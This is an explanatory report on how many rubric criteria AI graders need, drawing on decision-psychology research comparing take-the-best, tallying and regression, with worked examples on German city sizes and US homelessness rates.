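# When judging with a few cues matches judging with all of them, and how many criteria AI graders need

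## What are cues and criteria, and how does a judge combine them?

An AI grader is a language model that scores or compares text, usually another language model's answers. Developers use graders to rank answers, to measure how good a model is, and to produce scores for training other models. Many graders work from a rubric, a list of criteria such as "names the likely diagnosis" or "tells the reader when to see a doctor". The grader gives a verdict on each criterion, and a formula combines the verdicts into a score. Whoever sets up the grader has to choose how many criteria to include, and so needs to know what a list of thirty would add to a list of three.

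The number of criteria varies widely in current practice. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had a language model write 7 to 20 criteria for each prompt. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), a study of the medical summaries that Google's search engine generates, used physicians' rubrics with a median of 12 criteria per summary and a range from 2 to 48. The research tasks in *An Inspectable LLM Council for Multi-Model Research Answer Aggregation* (2026) came with 16 to 77 criteria each. Longer rubrics take more computation, most clearly when each criterion requires a separate request to the grader, as in the medical study.

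Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied how much information a judge needs to say which of two cities is larger, or which of two houses will sell for more. They found that one or a few facts often do as well as a regression on all of them. Their concepts apply fairly well to rubrics, though not in every case.

### The terms

A judge may be a person, a formula or an AI grader. The *target* is what the judge tries to get right, such as which of two cities has more homeless people per head or which of two answers is better. A *cue* is a piece of information about an object that helps predict the target. Rent control, for instance, is a cue to a city's homelessness rate. A *rubric* is a list of *criteria*, with any weights, and the grader's verdict on each criterion serves as a cue to the overall quality of the answer.

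A *reward labeler* is a grader whose scores are used to train another model. In experiments by Gunjal and colleagues, the model being trained wrote 16 answers to each prompt, GPT-4o-mini (a small OpenAI model) scored them against the rubric, and the training algorithm used those scores to adjust the model being trained.

In this report, a criterion is always a rubric item. The judgment literature uses "criterion" for the target of a judgment. For example, in *One-Reason Decision Making* (Gigerenzer, Martignon and colleagues, 2008), the homelessness rate is the criterion and rent control is a cue.

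*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a survey by Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), separates analytic criteria, which grade a dimension such as clarity on a scale, from atomic criteria, which ask a yes-or-no question. The arithmetic below assumes atomic criteria, scored 1 for "met" and 0 for "not met", because most of the judgment studies used cues of that form.

### How much is one cue worth?

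*Cue validity* is the proportion of correct choices a cue makes when used alone to decide between pairs of objects where one has the feature and the other lacks it. If the cue makes R right choices and W wrong ones across all such pairs, its validity is R/(R+W). A worthless cue has a validity near .50, and a perfect one has a validity of 1.00. In *Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way*, Gigerenzer and Goldstein (1996) calculated the validity of nine cues to the population of the 83 German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants. When only one city in a pair had a football team in the top league, that city was the larger one 87% of the time, so the cue's validity is .87.

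Pairs in which both cities have a team, or neither does, don't count toward that figure. They do lower the *discrimination rate*, which is the share of all pairs on which the cue differs. If a share x of the N objects has the feature and a share y lacks it, the rate is 2xy/(1 − 1/N). The rate is highest, just above one half, when half the objects have the feature.

The most valid cue on the German list shows why a judge needs to know both validity and discrimination rate. Being the national capital has a validity of 1.00, since no German city is larger than Berlin. But only 82 of the 3,403 possible pairs include Berlin, so the cue's discrimination rate is .02, and it doesn't help with the other pairs. *Simple heuristics from the Adaptive Toolbox*, a study of how people learn to order cues, also considers *success*, the probability of a correct choice, which combines the two numbers. For a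 judge who has only one cue, and tosses a coin whenever the cue is the same for both cities, success equals validity times discrimination rate, plus half the proportion of remaining pairs. Success is 51% for the capital cue, barely better than chance. It is 61% for the football cue and also for having a university, which has a validity of only .71 but differs between the cities in half of all pairs.

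Rare cues are also hard to learn about. In *Heuristics for Ordering Cue Search in Decision Making*, Todd and Dieckmann simulated judges who learned the order of cues while making decisions. The judges had little chance to learn how useful a cue was if it seldom differed between the two options. Once such a cue had moved down the order, more common cues decided most pairs before the judges reached it.

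Some rubric criteria resemble the capital cue. If only one answer in a hundred fails a medical criterion, that criterion may be decisive for that answer, but it doesn't help rank the rest. In *From Structure to Validity*, Qian, Chen and colleagues (2026) call a criterion effective if it separates answers of different quality and different grader models agree on the verdict. They measure the first property by how much the criterion's scores vary between two answers. This is close to a discrimination rate, but it doesn't measure validity, because a criterion can separate two answers and give the worse one a higher score. When they selected revised criteria using only their measures of these two properties, nearly 18% of the selections failed a separate check that the criterion suited the task.

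### Three ways to combine cues

*Take-the-best* goes through the cues one at a time:

1. Search: look up the most valid cue for both objects.
2. Stop: if one object has a 1 and the other does not, look no further. Otherwise go on to the next most valid cue.
3. Decide: choose the object with the 1. If the cues run out, guess.

Whatever the later cues would have shown, they cannot overturn the first one that differs. (The full version begins with a step for objects the judge has never heard of, which plays no role when both are familiar.)

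*Tallying* gives every cue the same weight. The judge counts the 1s for each object and picks the object with more, guessing if they tie.

A *linear rule* multiplies each cue by a weight, adds the results and picks the option with the higher sum. The weights can be set by any method. Multiple regression, the standard statistical method for setting them, finds the weights that bring the sums as close as possible to known values of the target, and it accounts for overlap between the cues.

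The rules require different amounts of prior knowledge. Regression needs a numerical weight for each cue, take-the-best needs only the order of the validities, and tallying needs only each cue's direction, meaning whether a 1 points to more or less of the target (Katsikopoulos, Schooler and Hertwig, 2010, *The Robust Beauty of Ordinary Information*). Finding the order for nine cues across 3,403 pairs of German cities takes 30,627 checks, each on a pair whose right answer is already known. Directions take much less work to obtain, and whoever writes a rubric supplies them by writing it. Of the 41,180 criteria in *Does the Citation Matter?*, 28,962 describe content that an answer should contain and 12,218 describe content that it should avoid.

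Most rubric scores are linear rules. Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Criteria Matter*, write the score of an answer as

s = Σ wₖvₖ

where vₖ is 1 if the grader finds criterion k met and 0 if not, and the weights wₖ are zero or more and add up to 1. With K criteria and every weight equal to 1/K, this is tallying. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, give the same weighted sum as the reward in training. Gunjal and colleagues assign 1.0 to an "essential" item, 0.7 to an "important" one and 0.3 to an "optional" one, then divide by the total weight. On a rubric with one item of each sort, an answer that meets the essential and the optional items scores 1.3/2.0, or 0.65.

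Answer A's score minus answer B's score is the sum of wₖ(vₖ(A) − vₖ(B)), so any criterion with the same verdict on both answers cancels out. A criterion that all the answers meet therefore does not affect their ranking, however heavy its weight. It still raises every score, which matters to anyone who reads the score as a measurement.

Some graders modify or replace the formula. *Autorubric*, an open-source grading framework (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), allows negative weights for faults and limits the final score to between 0 and 1, so two answers whose penalties take them below zero both score 0, even if one is much worse. Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the grader the whole rubric and asking for a single rating from 1 to 10. The language model then combines the criteria internally, and nobody can read off the weight it gives each one.

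### Four cities

Readers can apply all three rules by hand to a small table from Gigerenzer and colleagues. It comes from data on 50 American cities and lists six cues in order of their validity over the full set, starting with rent control at .90. Rent control is a yes-or-no fact, but the other five cues were numbers, so the researchers turned them into 1s and 0s by splitting the cities at the median.

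| | Los Angeles | Chicago | New York | New Orleans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homeless people per million | 10,526 | 6,618 | 5,024 | 2,671 |
| Rent control | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Vacancy rate below median | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Temperature above median | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Unemployment above median | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Poverty above median | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Public housing below median | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Number of 1s | 6 | 4 | 5 | 3 |

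Los Angeles has rent control and Chicago does not, so take-the-best stops at the first cue and correctly picks Los Angeles. Tallying also picks Los Angeles, by 6 to 4.

Comparing Los Angeles with New York takes much longer. The two cities match on rent control, vacancies, temperature, unemployment and poverty, and differ only on the sixth cue, public housing, which correctly points to Los Angeles. Tallying also picks Los Angeles, 6 to 5.

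Both rules give the wrong answer for Chicago and New York. Chicago has the higher rate, but take-the-best uses only the rent control cue and picks New York, which has rent control. Tallying uses five more cues and also picks New York, by 5 to 4.

Both rules give the correct answer for the remaining pairs, so each is right on five of the six. Take-the-best uses 12 cue comparisons, an average of two per pair, while tallying uses all 36.

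Suppose a linear rule gives the six cues invented weights that follow their order of validity, from 6 for rent control, the most valid, down to 1 for public housing, the least valid. Los Angeles then scores 21, New York 20, Chicago 11 and New Orleans 9, and the rule makes the same single mistake of ranking New York above Chicago. These two cities differ only on rent control, temperature and public housing, so other positive weights can correct the mistake only if public housing weighs more than rent control and temperature together.

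### Fitting and predicting

Take-the-best gets all six pairs right if it checks public housing first. Among these four cities, public housing differs on four pairs and is correct on all of them, while rent control also differs on four but is wrong on one. Over all 50 cities, however, public housing has the lowest validity of the six cues, so there is little reason to trust this order on the other 46.

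A rule fits well if it gives the right answers on the cases used to set its cue order or weights. It predicts well if it also gives the right answers on cases that had no part in choosing the cues, their order or their weights. Its accuracy on those new cases is its *held-out accuracy*. For the homelessness data, Gigerenzer and colleagues drew half of the cities at random, calculated the validities and regression weights from that half, and then tested each rule on pairs from the other half. They say a rule *overfits* if some other rule does no better on the first half but beats it on the second.

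The extreme case is a method that memorizes the target value for every pattern of cues in the known cases. No method can fit those cases better, and this one averaged 85% correct across 20 data sets. But it can't predict the value of a new object whose pattern isn't among them. Regression has a milder form of the same weakness. It must estimate at least one number per cue, and with few cases some of those numbers will reflect chance features of the sample. Extra cues can therefore improve the fit to known cases while making predictions about new ones worse.

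Tuning a rubric has the same risk. If a developer drops, reorders and reweights criteria until the scores agree with human choices on a hundred pairs of answers, that agreement shows only how well the rubric fits those pairs. The developer needs fresh pairs to find out whether the shorter rubric is any good. In their experiment on choosing criteria, Qian and colleagues used six answers per question for the selection and kept those answers out of the final test.

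### Where criteria differ from cues

Whether Los Angeles has rent control is a matter of record, but a grader has to judge whether an answer "explains the risks clearly", and the grader can be wrong. Even on yes-or-no criteria, three of the cheaper current language models matched the human verdict only 70 to 80% of the time in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026). A rubric score can therefore mislead in two ways, because a criterion may be a poor guide to quality and the verdict on it may be mistaken. The outcome being predicted is also more subjective, since "the better answer" usually means the one that people preferred, whereas homelessness rates come from counts.

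Validity is also harder to estimate for a criterion than for a cue. Rent control applies to all 50 cities, so its validity can be estimated from whichever of the 1,225 pairs differ on it. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, 35,028 of the 41,180 criteria each apply to only one conversation. Finding R and W for such a criterion requires several answers to the same question and a trustworthy opinion on which of them are better. Without these, one can pool similar criteria and hope that their validities are similar.

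Take-the-best saves effort because the judge can stop before checking every cue. A grader that gets one criterion per request could save effort the same way. If the grader gets the whole rubric in a single request, stopping early saves nothing, and only a shorter rubric reduces the work.

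## How well have few-cue rules done against regression?

The first challenge to regression concerned its weights. On the cases used to fit it, a regression's predictions correlate with the target at least as well as those of any other linear rule using the same cues. In 1974 the psychologists Dawes and Corrigan tested weights not fitted to any data. They put the cues on a common scale, decided in advance whether each cue should raise or lower the prediction, and drew the size of each weight at random. They built 10,000 such rules for each of five prediction tasks, and also tried giving every cue the same weight.

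Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, compared these rules with human judges and with regression. The figures are correlations between prediction and target, where 1 is perfect and 0 is worthless. The regression figures are for cases not used to set the weights. Two of the five tasks used the same students with different judges, so they share a row.

| Target and cues | Average judge | Average random weights | Equal weights | Regression on new cases |
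|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis in 861 patients, 11 test scores | .28 | .30 | .34 | .46 |
| First-year grades of 90 graduate students, 10 cues | .33 and .37 | .51 | .60 | .57 |
| Later faculty ratings of 111 graduate students, 3 cues | .19 | .39 | .48 | .38 |
| Values that experimenters assigned to ellipses, 3 cues | .84 | .84 | .97 | none given |

Equal weights did better than the average judge every time. They also did better than regression for both groups of students, but regression was well ahead for the patients. By Dawes's rule of thumb, regression needs 15 to 20 cases per cue before its weights beat equal ones on new cases. That fits the results for the patients, who numbered 78 per test score, and for the students with grades, who numbered only 9 per cue. It fits the faculty ratings less well, because equal weights led by .10 even though half of that sample still provided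 about 18 students per cue. With about 55 students in each half, though, chance alone could easily shift a correlation by that much.

Gigerenzer and Brighton, in *Homo Heuristicus* (2009), point out that the comparison was slightly uneven, because only the regression weights were fitted on one half of the data and tested on the other. This probably mattered little, because Dawes and Corrigan had fixed the directions of the cues in advance, so the equal-wehts model had almost nothing left to fit.

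Dawes argues that the judges did poorly because experts are good at choosing and coding cues but bad at adding them up. In a study by Einhorn, doctors coded features of biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease and then rated the overall severity of each case. Their ratings had practically no correlation with how long the patients lived, but a regression on the features they had coded did predict survival.

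In one of Dawes's examples, 43 bank loan officers used five financial ratios to predict which of 60 firms would go bankrupt within three years. On average, they classified 74% of the firms correctly, and linear models reached about 78% on new cases. The ratio of assets to liabilities, used alone, classified 48 of the 60 correctly, or 80%. That was about one firm more than the linear models, so the two performed about equally well, but only 9 of the loan officers beat the single ratio.

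Equal weights can also settle a choice when there is no measured outcome to fit weights to. In 1974 the Denver police wanted a new type of bullet, and city policymakers could not agree on how to trade off stopping power against the risk of serious injury and the risk to bystanders. Hammond and Adelman had ballistics experts rate the bullets on each of the three, then weighted the ratings equally. This method identified a bullet that experts rated better than the existing one on all three, and the city adopted it. Because there was no outcome to check against, the case could not show that equal weights predict well.

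### The flat maximum

In many prediction tasks, weights can differ somewhat from the best ones and still predict almost as well. Decision researchers call this a *flat maximum*, because a plot of accuracy against the weights is nearly level around its highest point.

Suppose two uncorrelated cues, X and Y, are measured on the same scale. One rule adds them equally, X + Y, and another counts Y double, X + 2Y. The correlation between the two sums is 3/√(2 × 5), or .95. If the cues are normally distributed, the two rules put about 90% of all pairs in the same order, and they tend to disagree on pairs with similar totals.

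Dawes gives a more extreme case, in which one rule doubles Y and the other doubles X. The two sums still correlate at .80 if the cues are uncorrelated. If the cues correlate at r, the sums correlate at (4 + 5r)/(5 + 4r), which is .93 when r is .5 and only .50 when r is −.5. Weights therefore matter least when the cues overlap and a good deal more when they are negatively correlated. Einhorn and Hogarth (1975) compared equal weights with regression weights in the general case. They found that the lowest possible correlation between the two sums rises as the cues overlap more and falls as the number of cues grows.

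Einhorn and Hogarth also asked when equal weights would predict better than regression. In Gigerenzer and Brighton's summary, this happens when the best linear rule explains no more than half of the variation in the target, there are ten or fewer objects per cue, and the cues are correlated. Regression on a small sample can also get the relative importance of two cues backwards, which equal weights cannot do.

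The early work on equal weights kept every cue, so it doesn't show that a judge can do without most of them. Dropping a cue means giving it a weight of zero, which is a bigger change than doubling its weight. In the example above, X alone correlates with X + Y at only .71 and puts about 75% of pairs in the same order. If the two cues correlate at .5, the figures are .87 and 83%. Rules that use only a few cues therefore had to be tested separately.

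### The German cities

Gigerenzer and Goldstein ran such a test in 1996, on the 83 German cities and nine cues described earlier. They expected take-the-best, which decides each pair on one cue, to lose a little accuracy in exchange for its simplicity. They asked colleagues in statistics and economics to suggest methods that would do better. The colleagues suggested regression, tallying, a version of tallying that weights each cue by its validity, and two linear rules that also subtract points for every feature a city is known to lack.

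The simulated judges had gaps in their knowledge, as real people do. Each recognized from none to all of the 83 cities, and knew 0, 10, 20, 50, 75 or 100% of the facts about the cities they recognized. Gigerenzer and Goldstein created 500 judges for each combination and gave each one all 3,403 pairs of cities, for a total of about 858 million choices.

If a judge using take-the-best recognized only one of two cities, the judge picked that one. The other methods treated recognition as a tenth cue. In a pilot study of 26 students in Chicago, the German cities the students recognized were larger than the ones they didn't in about 80% of comparisons, and the simulation used that figure.

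The table shows the percentage of correct choices at three levels of knowledge, and the average over all levels from 10% to 100%. Minimalist is a variant of take-the-best that tries the cues in random order, so it requires only knowing whether each cue predicts a higher or lower value.

| Rule | 10% of facts known | 50% known | 100% known | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best | 62.1 | 66.3 | 69.1 | 65.8 |
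| Tallying weighted by validity | 62.1 | 66.3 | 69.3 | 65.8 |
| Regression | 62.5 | 65.7 | 69.4 | 65.7 |
| Tallying | 62.0 | 65.9 | 69.1 | 65.6 |
| Minimalist | 61.9 | 65.0 | 67.4 | 64.7 |
| Validity weights, with points subtracted | 62.3 | 62.3 | 62.5 | 62.3 |
| Equal weights, with points subtracted | 62.1 | 62.1 | 62.2 | 62.1 |

The percentages are low because they include judges who recognized few or no cities and so often had to guess. The first four rules scored almost the same. Take-the-best looked up an average of 5.9 of the 20 facts available for each pair (ten per city, counting recognition).

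The two rules at the bottom did badly because they often chose a city that the judge had never heard of, a problem that has little to do with weights. Most German cities lack most of the nine features, so a city that the judge knew well collected many minus points, while an unrecognized city collected only one. When Gigerenzer and Goldstein made both rules choose the recognized city, the gap disappeared.

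The design of such a contest can greatly affect the result. In an early run, another variant, take-the-last, which starts with whichever cue decided the previous pair, beat everything else by about 10 percentage points. It had an accidental advantage because the researchers presented the pairs in a systematic order. They started with the largest city against all the others, so a cue that had just pointed to the larger city was likely to do so again. With the pairs in random order, the advantage vanished and take-the-last scored just below Minimalist.

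The 1996 contest leaves a serious gap in the evidence about prediction because it tested neither rule on cities outside the data used to set it up. Regression's weights came from the true populations of all 83 cities, including those that the judge did not recognize, and take-the-best had the correct order of validities. The tie therefore shows only that a rule using one cue per pair can do about as well as a weighted sum on a known set of cities.

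### Twenty data sets

Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein studied that question in 1999 using 20 data sets, each with 11 to 395 objects and 3 to 19 cues. The targets included house prices, professors' salaries, rainfall, obesity at age 18 and the dropout rates of Chicago high schools. Ten of the sets came from a textbook on applied regression, so the collection was not obviously chosen to make regression fail. The researchers fitted each rule to half of the objects, then used it to choose between paired objects from the other half.

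Todd and Gigerenzer (2000), in *Simple heuristics*, give the averages over all 20 sets:

| Rule | Cues looked up per pair | Correct on known objects | Correct on new objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best | 2.4 | 75% | 71% |
| Tallying | 7.7 | 73% | 69% |
| Regression | 7.7 | 77% | 68% |
| Minimalist | 2.2 | 69% | 65% |

Regression was the most accurate rule on the objects it was fitted to, but its accuracy fell by nine points on new ones. The other three rules lost four points each, so take-the-best was the most accurate on new objects, using less than a third of the cues. Gigerenzer and Brighton recall asking audiences at the time to guess the outcome. Experienced decision theorists consistently expected take-the-best to finish 5 to 10 points behind regression, and none guessed that it would win.

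The homelessness data from the previous section belong to this collection and gave the same result. Regression fitted the known cities best, but take-the-best predicted best for new ones. Gigerenzer and colleagues report that take-the-best and Minimalist used an average of between 2.1 and 2.4 cues per pair, while the linear rules used all six. Splitting five of those cues at the median may have disadvantaged regression somewhat, because regression can use a city's exact vacancy rate and take-the-best in this form cannot.

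Minimalist uses one cue per pair, as take-the-best does, but scores six points lower on new objects. The two rules differ only in the order of the cues, so knowing which cues are most valid improved accuracy by more than the gap between take-the-best and regression.

Take-the-best looked up 2.4 cues on average, but that is not the number a judge needs to have. It had 7.7 cues available on average, and went further down the list whenever the first cues were the same for both objects. On the German cities, the three most valid cues differ on 2%, 25% and 30% of pairs. Even if no two of them ever differed on the same pair, they would settle only 57% of pairs, and a judge with only those cues would have to guess on at least 43%. Cutting a rubric down to its three best criteria is therefore different from having a grader read a long rubric in order until a criterion differs. The 1999 result supports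 reading the long rubric in order more directly than it supports cutting the rubric down.

### Methods more powerful than regression

Stronger methods than ordinary regression exist, so its losses to take-the-best might be due more to regression's weaknesses than to extra cues having little value. Martignon and Laskey (1999) added two methods to the comparison that use Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that one object ranks above the other, given all their cues. Naive Bayes simplifies the calculation by assuming that the cues are unrelated to each other once the target is known. The other, a Bayesian network, estimates which cues depend on which, and took days of computing time.

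On the same 20 problems, the network predicted best. Take-the-best came within three percentage points of it on average, and naive Bayes fell in between. So using all the cues and modelling the links between them improved accuracy, but only slightly.

In *Fast, frugal, and rational*, Chater, Oaksford and colleagues (2003) applied methods from psychology and machine learning to the same German cities. One was a small neural network with two hidden units. Another, C4.5, builds a decision tree in which the value of each cue determines which cue to check next. Two more methods compared each new pair of cities with stored pairs. The simpler one, nearest neighbour, copies the answer from the most similar stored pair, and the other takes a weighted vote among all of them.

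Each method learned from a portion of the 6,806 ordered comparisons between cities and was then tested on all 6,806. Take-the-best was the most accurate when the training sample was small, and nearly as good as the others when it was large. Chater and colleagues concluded that the task does not separate methods well. Because so many different methods score about the same, they saw take-the-best's accuracy as no strong reason to think that people use it.

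However, the 6,806 comparisons in their final test included the ones used for training, so a method could get those right by memorizing the answers, and it could memorize more of them as the training sample grew. Brighton's 2006 reanalysis, described by Gigerenzer and Brighton, corrected this by testing each method only on data not used to train it. Take-the-best then beat all the other methods at every sample size. Brighton found much the same across the 20 data sets, and a second type of decision tree did no better than the first.

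Brighton also tested a version of take-the-best that ordered its cues by *conditional* validity, which counts only the pairs that earlier cues have left undecided, instead of plain validity. On new cities, this change reduced take-the-best to the level of the more complex methods, even though those undecided pairs are the only ones for which a later cue is needed. In a related test on the German cities, Martignon and Hoffrage searched every possible order of the nine cues for the one that worked best on half of the cities. Over 100 random splits, that order did worse on the other half than a simple ranking by validity.

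Simulations of the city task by Persson and Juslin (1999), cited by Chater and colleagues, are an important exception. Two methods outperformed take-the-best on small samples, where it is supposed to do well. One of them, PROBEX, judges by similarity to remembered examples. The other, ridge regression, uses every cue but keeps the weights closer to zero than ordinary regression does, so that chance features of a small sample affect them less. This suggests that some of regression's losses came from weights that fit the sample too closely, and that a judge can fix this by restraining the weights while keeping all the cues.

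In *Learning From Small Samples*, the widest comparison of simple rules, Şimşek and Buckmann (2015) used 63 natural data sets to study how quickly a judge can learn three kinds of rule: relying on a single cue, going through cues in order as take-the-best does, and tallying. They found, both by mathematical analysis and on the data, that a judge makes substantial progress with only a few training examples.

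Some arithmetic makes this plausible. Suppose a cue has a validity of .80 and the judge does not know which way it points. One pair on which the cue differs will show the right direction 80% of the time. The majority of three such pairs, chosen independently, will be right 90% of the time, and the majority of five 94%. For a cue with a validity of only .60, five pairs give the right direction 68% of the time, but a mistake about a weak cue also reduces accuracy less. Tallying has to learn only these directions, whereas five pairs give very little information about the size of a regression weight.

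### How large are the differences?

The differences in accuracy between these methods are small on average. Take-the-best was three percentage points more accurate than regression in the 1999 contest and two points more accurate than tallying, and it was up to three points less accurate than the Bayesian network. On 100 new pairs, the choice of method changes the number of correct answers by about three. All the methods score well above the 50 expected from guessing, but none is close to 100.

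Gigerenzer and Brighton give 95% confidence intervals of no more than 0.4 percentage points for take-the-best, tallying and regression on each of the 20 data sets. The lead is therefore unlikely to be due to how the objects were split in half. But these intervals show how precisely the researchers measured each rule on a given data set, not how much the result varies across data sets. An average lead of three points could combine large wins on some data sets with large losses on others.

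The older studies show how wide that spread can be. Among the tasks that Dawes reported, equal weights ranged from .10 ahead of regression to .12 behind it. Over the full set of German cities, take-the-best, tallying and regression were within half a percentage point of each other. The 20 data sets also differ greatly in size. Testing on half of the objects gives 10 or 15 pairs in a set of 11, and more than 19,000 in a set of 395. In the smaller set, a regression with just three cues has to estimate four numbers from five or six objects. Both sets count equally in the average, so a few tiny sets, where regression has almost no data to learn from, could account for a good part of its deficit.

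Across three decades of comparisons, simple rules and regression have usually been about equally accurate. This held for targets as different as students' grades and city populations, but not for the psychiatric diagnoses, where regression was clearly better than equal weights. The results are evidence against assuming that a grader must lose accuracy whenever it ignores a criterion, but the averages don't show whether a few criteria are enough for a particular rubric. Small training samples explain part of regression's trouble on new objects, but they cannot explain the tie on the German cities in 1996, when regression had all the data. Something about the cues themselves must have made relying on the first one that differed between two cities about as accurate as using the whole list, and a later study of 51 data sets investigated what it was.

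## Which patterns of cues let the first few settle the answer?

Let dₖ be object A's value on cue k minus object B's, so a yes-or-no cue gives 1, −1 or, if the two objects match, 0. A linear rule with weights wₖ picks A when Σ wₖdₖ is positive and B when it is negative. If the first few terms fix the sign of that sum, a judge who skips the remaining cues makes the same choice as the linear rule.

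Three patterns of cues can settle the sign early. Below, all weights are positive, and each cue is coded so that 1 points to more of the target.

### Dominance

A *dominates* B if A is at least as good on every cue and better on at least one. A then has the higher weighted sum whatever the weights, as long as they are all positive, because no cue counts against A and at least one counts for it. Tallying also picks A, and so does take-the-best, in whatever order it checks the cues, because any cue that differs must favour A. When one option dominates, a judge needs to know only the direction of each cue to pick it.

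Among the four American cities in the earlier table, Los Angeles has all six features and so dominates the other three. New York dominates New Orleans. All three rules also agreed on the remaining two of the six pairs, Chicago with New Orleans and Chicago with New York.

### Cumulative dominance

Suppose the judge also knows the order of the weights, w₁ ≥ w₂ ≥ w₃, but not their sizes. The sum for three cues can be regrouped:

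w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + w₃d₃ = (w₁ − w₂)d₁ + (w₂ − w₃)(d₁ + d₂) + w₃(d₁ + d₂ + d₃)

Multiplying out the right side gives the left side. Each term on the right is a running total of the differences multiplied by the gap between two neighbouring weights or, in the final term, by the last weight. None of these multipliers can be negative if the order is correct. So if no running total is negative, the sum can't be negative either, whatever the exact weights. A *cumulatively dominates* B when no running total is negative and at least one is positive.

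Şimşek, in *Linear Decision Rule as Aspiration for Simple Decision Heuristics*, illustrates this with two piles of coins. One has 6 one-dollar coins, 4 fifty-cent coins and 2 ten-cent coins, and the other has 3, 5 and 1 of the same coins. The first pile does not dominate, because it has fewer fifty-cent coins. But its running totals, starting from the most valuable coin, are 6, 10 and 12 against 3, 8 and 9, so it is worth more in any currency where the three coins keep the same order of value.

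The running totals also show cumulative dominance in the two remaining pairs of cities. In the order of the table, Chicago minus New Orleans gives differences of 0, 1, −1, 0, 0 and 1, with running totals of 0, 1, 0, 0, 0 and 1. Chicago therefore cumulatively dominates New Orleans, and it has the higher homelessness rate. New York minus Chicago gives running totals of 1, 1, 2, 2, 2 and 1, so New York cumulatively dominates Chicago. Every linear rule whose weights follow that order therefore picks New York, which is wrong. Both kinds of dominance guarantee that the rules will agree with each other, but not that their answer will be correct.

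Take-the-best always picks the cumulatively dominant object if it checks the cues in order of weight. The first difference that isn't zero is also the first running total that isn't zero, so it has to be positive. Tallying uses only the last running total, the difference between the two counts, so it picks the same object or ties.

A judge who knows only the order of the weights can't do better than this test. Baucells Alibés, Carrasco López and Hogarth (2006), in *Cumulative Dominance and Heuristic Performance in Binary Multi-Attribute Choice*, give a short proof of a result they credit to Kirkwood and Sarin. If A scores at least as high as B under every set of weights in the right order, it does so under the weights (1, 0, 0), (½, ½, 0) and (⅓, ⅓, ⅓). The differences between A's and B's scores under these weights are the three running totals divided by 1, 2 and 3, so none of the totals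 can be negative. So when neither object cumulatively dominates the other, two people who agree on the order of the criteria could still disagree about which object is better.

With yes-or-no cues, cumulative dominance is hard to break. The first cue that differs gives one object a lead of 1, and at least two later cues must favor the other object before the running total drops below zero. With only two cues, the total can't drop below zero.

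### Noncompensatory weights

The third pattern depends only on the cues' weights. Weights are *noncompensatory* if each one exceeds the sum of all the smaller ones, as in 8, 4, 2, 1. They are *compensatory* if some group of smaller weights adds up to at least as much as a larger one.

Martignon and Hoffrage proved that with yes-or-no cues and noncompensatory weights, take-the-best always chooses as the linear rule does, provided it checks the cues in order of weight. Suppose cue k is the first that differs, and it favours A. It adds wₖ to A's lead over B. At worst, every later cue favours B, and together they subtract wₖ₊₁ + wₖ₊₂ + … , which is less than wₖ by the definition of noncompensatory weights. A stays ahead, so both rules pick A. If no cue differs, both rules have to guess. With the weights 8, 4, 2, 1, this is the same as comparing binary numbers, where 1000 (8) is larger than 0111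 (7) even though its last three digits are all smaller.

Gigerenzer and colleagues conclude that no linear rule can predict better than take-the-best in such an environment. This holds only if the cues are yes-or-no and the best linear rule has noncompensatory weights in the same order as the validities that take-the-best uses. With numeric cues, a large difference on a later cue can outweigh a small one on an earlier cue. If A leads by 0.1 on a cue with a weight of 8 and trails by 0.5 on one with a weight of 4, the sum is 0.8 − 2.0 = −1.2, so the linear rule decides against A.

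Long rubrics are unlikely to have noncompensatory weights. With 12 criteria, the heaviest would have to weigh more than 1,000 times as much as the lightest. The weights that Gunjal and colleagues used are not noncompensatory even with one essential, one important and one optional item, because the important and optional items together exactly balance the essential one. If take-the-best and linear rules agreed only when weights were noncompensatory, their agreement would be of little use to anyone designing a grader.

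### All 28 pairs with three cues

Hogarth and Karelaia (2003), in *"Take-the-Best" and other simple strategies*, worked out how often judging with a few cues still matches judging with all of them when the weights are compensatory. Three yes-or-no cues allow eight profiles, from (1,1,1) to (0,0,0), which make 28 pairs. The right answer for each pair is whatever the linear rule chooses, so the target has no noise and no rule loses accuracy because of a badly estimated cue order.

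Dominance settles 19 of the 28 pairs. The table shows the other nine under compensatory weights, where the first cue weighs more than either of the others but less than both combined.

| Pair | Running totals | Take-the-best | Tallying |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1,0) and (1,0,1) | 0, 1, 0 | right | tie |
| (1,1,0) and (0,1,1) | 1, 1, 0 | right | tie |
| (1,1,0) and (0,0,1) | 1, 2, 1 | right | right |
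| (1,0,1) and (0,1,1) | 1, 0, 0 | right | tie |
| (1,0,1) and (0,1,0) | 1, 0, 1 | right | right |
| (1,0,0) and (0,1,1) | 1, 0, −1 | wrong | right |
| (1,0,0) and (0,1,0) | 1, 0, 0 | right | tie |
| (1,0,0) and (0,0,1) | 1, 1, 0 | right | tie |
| (0,1,0) and (0,0,1) | 0, 1, 0 | right | tie |

Take-the-best gets 27 of the 28 pairs right, or 96%. Tallying ties on six pairs and gets the rest right. It has to guess on the ties and gets three of them right on average, so it scores 25 out of 28, or 89%.

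Take-the-best gets only one pair wrong, and it is the only pair without cumulative dominance. With weights of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, the profile (1,0,0) scores 0.40 and (0,1,1) scores 0.60, but take-the-best stops at the first cue and picks (1,0,0). If the weights were 0.55, 0.25 and 0.20, (1,0,0) would score higher, by 0.55 to 0.45. Take-the-best would then be right on all 28 pairs, while tallying would get this pair wrong and its accuracy would fall to 86%.

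A mixed rule, which tallies first and uses take-the-best to break ties, gets all 28 pairs right under compensatory weights and 27 under noncompensatory ones. Hogarth and Karelaia recommend it for a judge who is unsure which cue matters most. The judge doesn't have to set weights but still has to check every cue.

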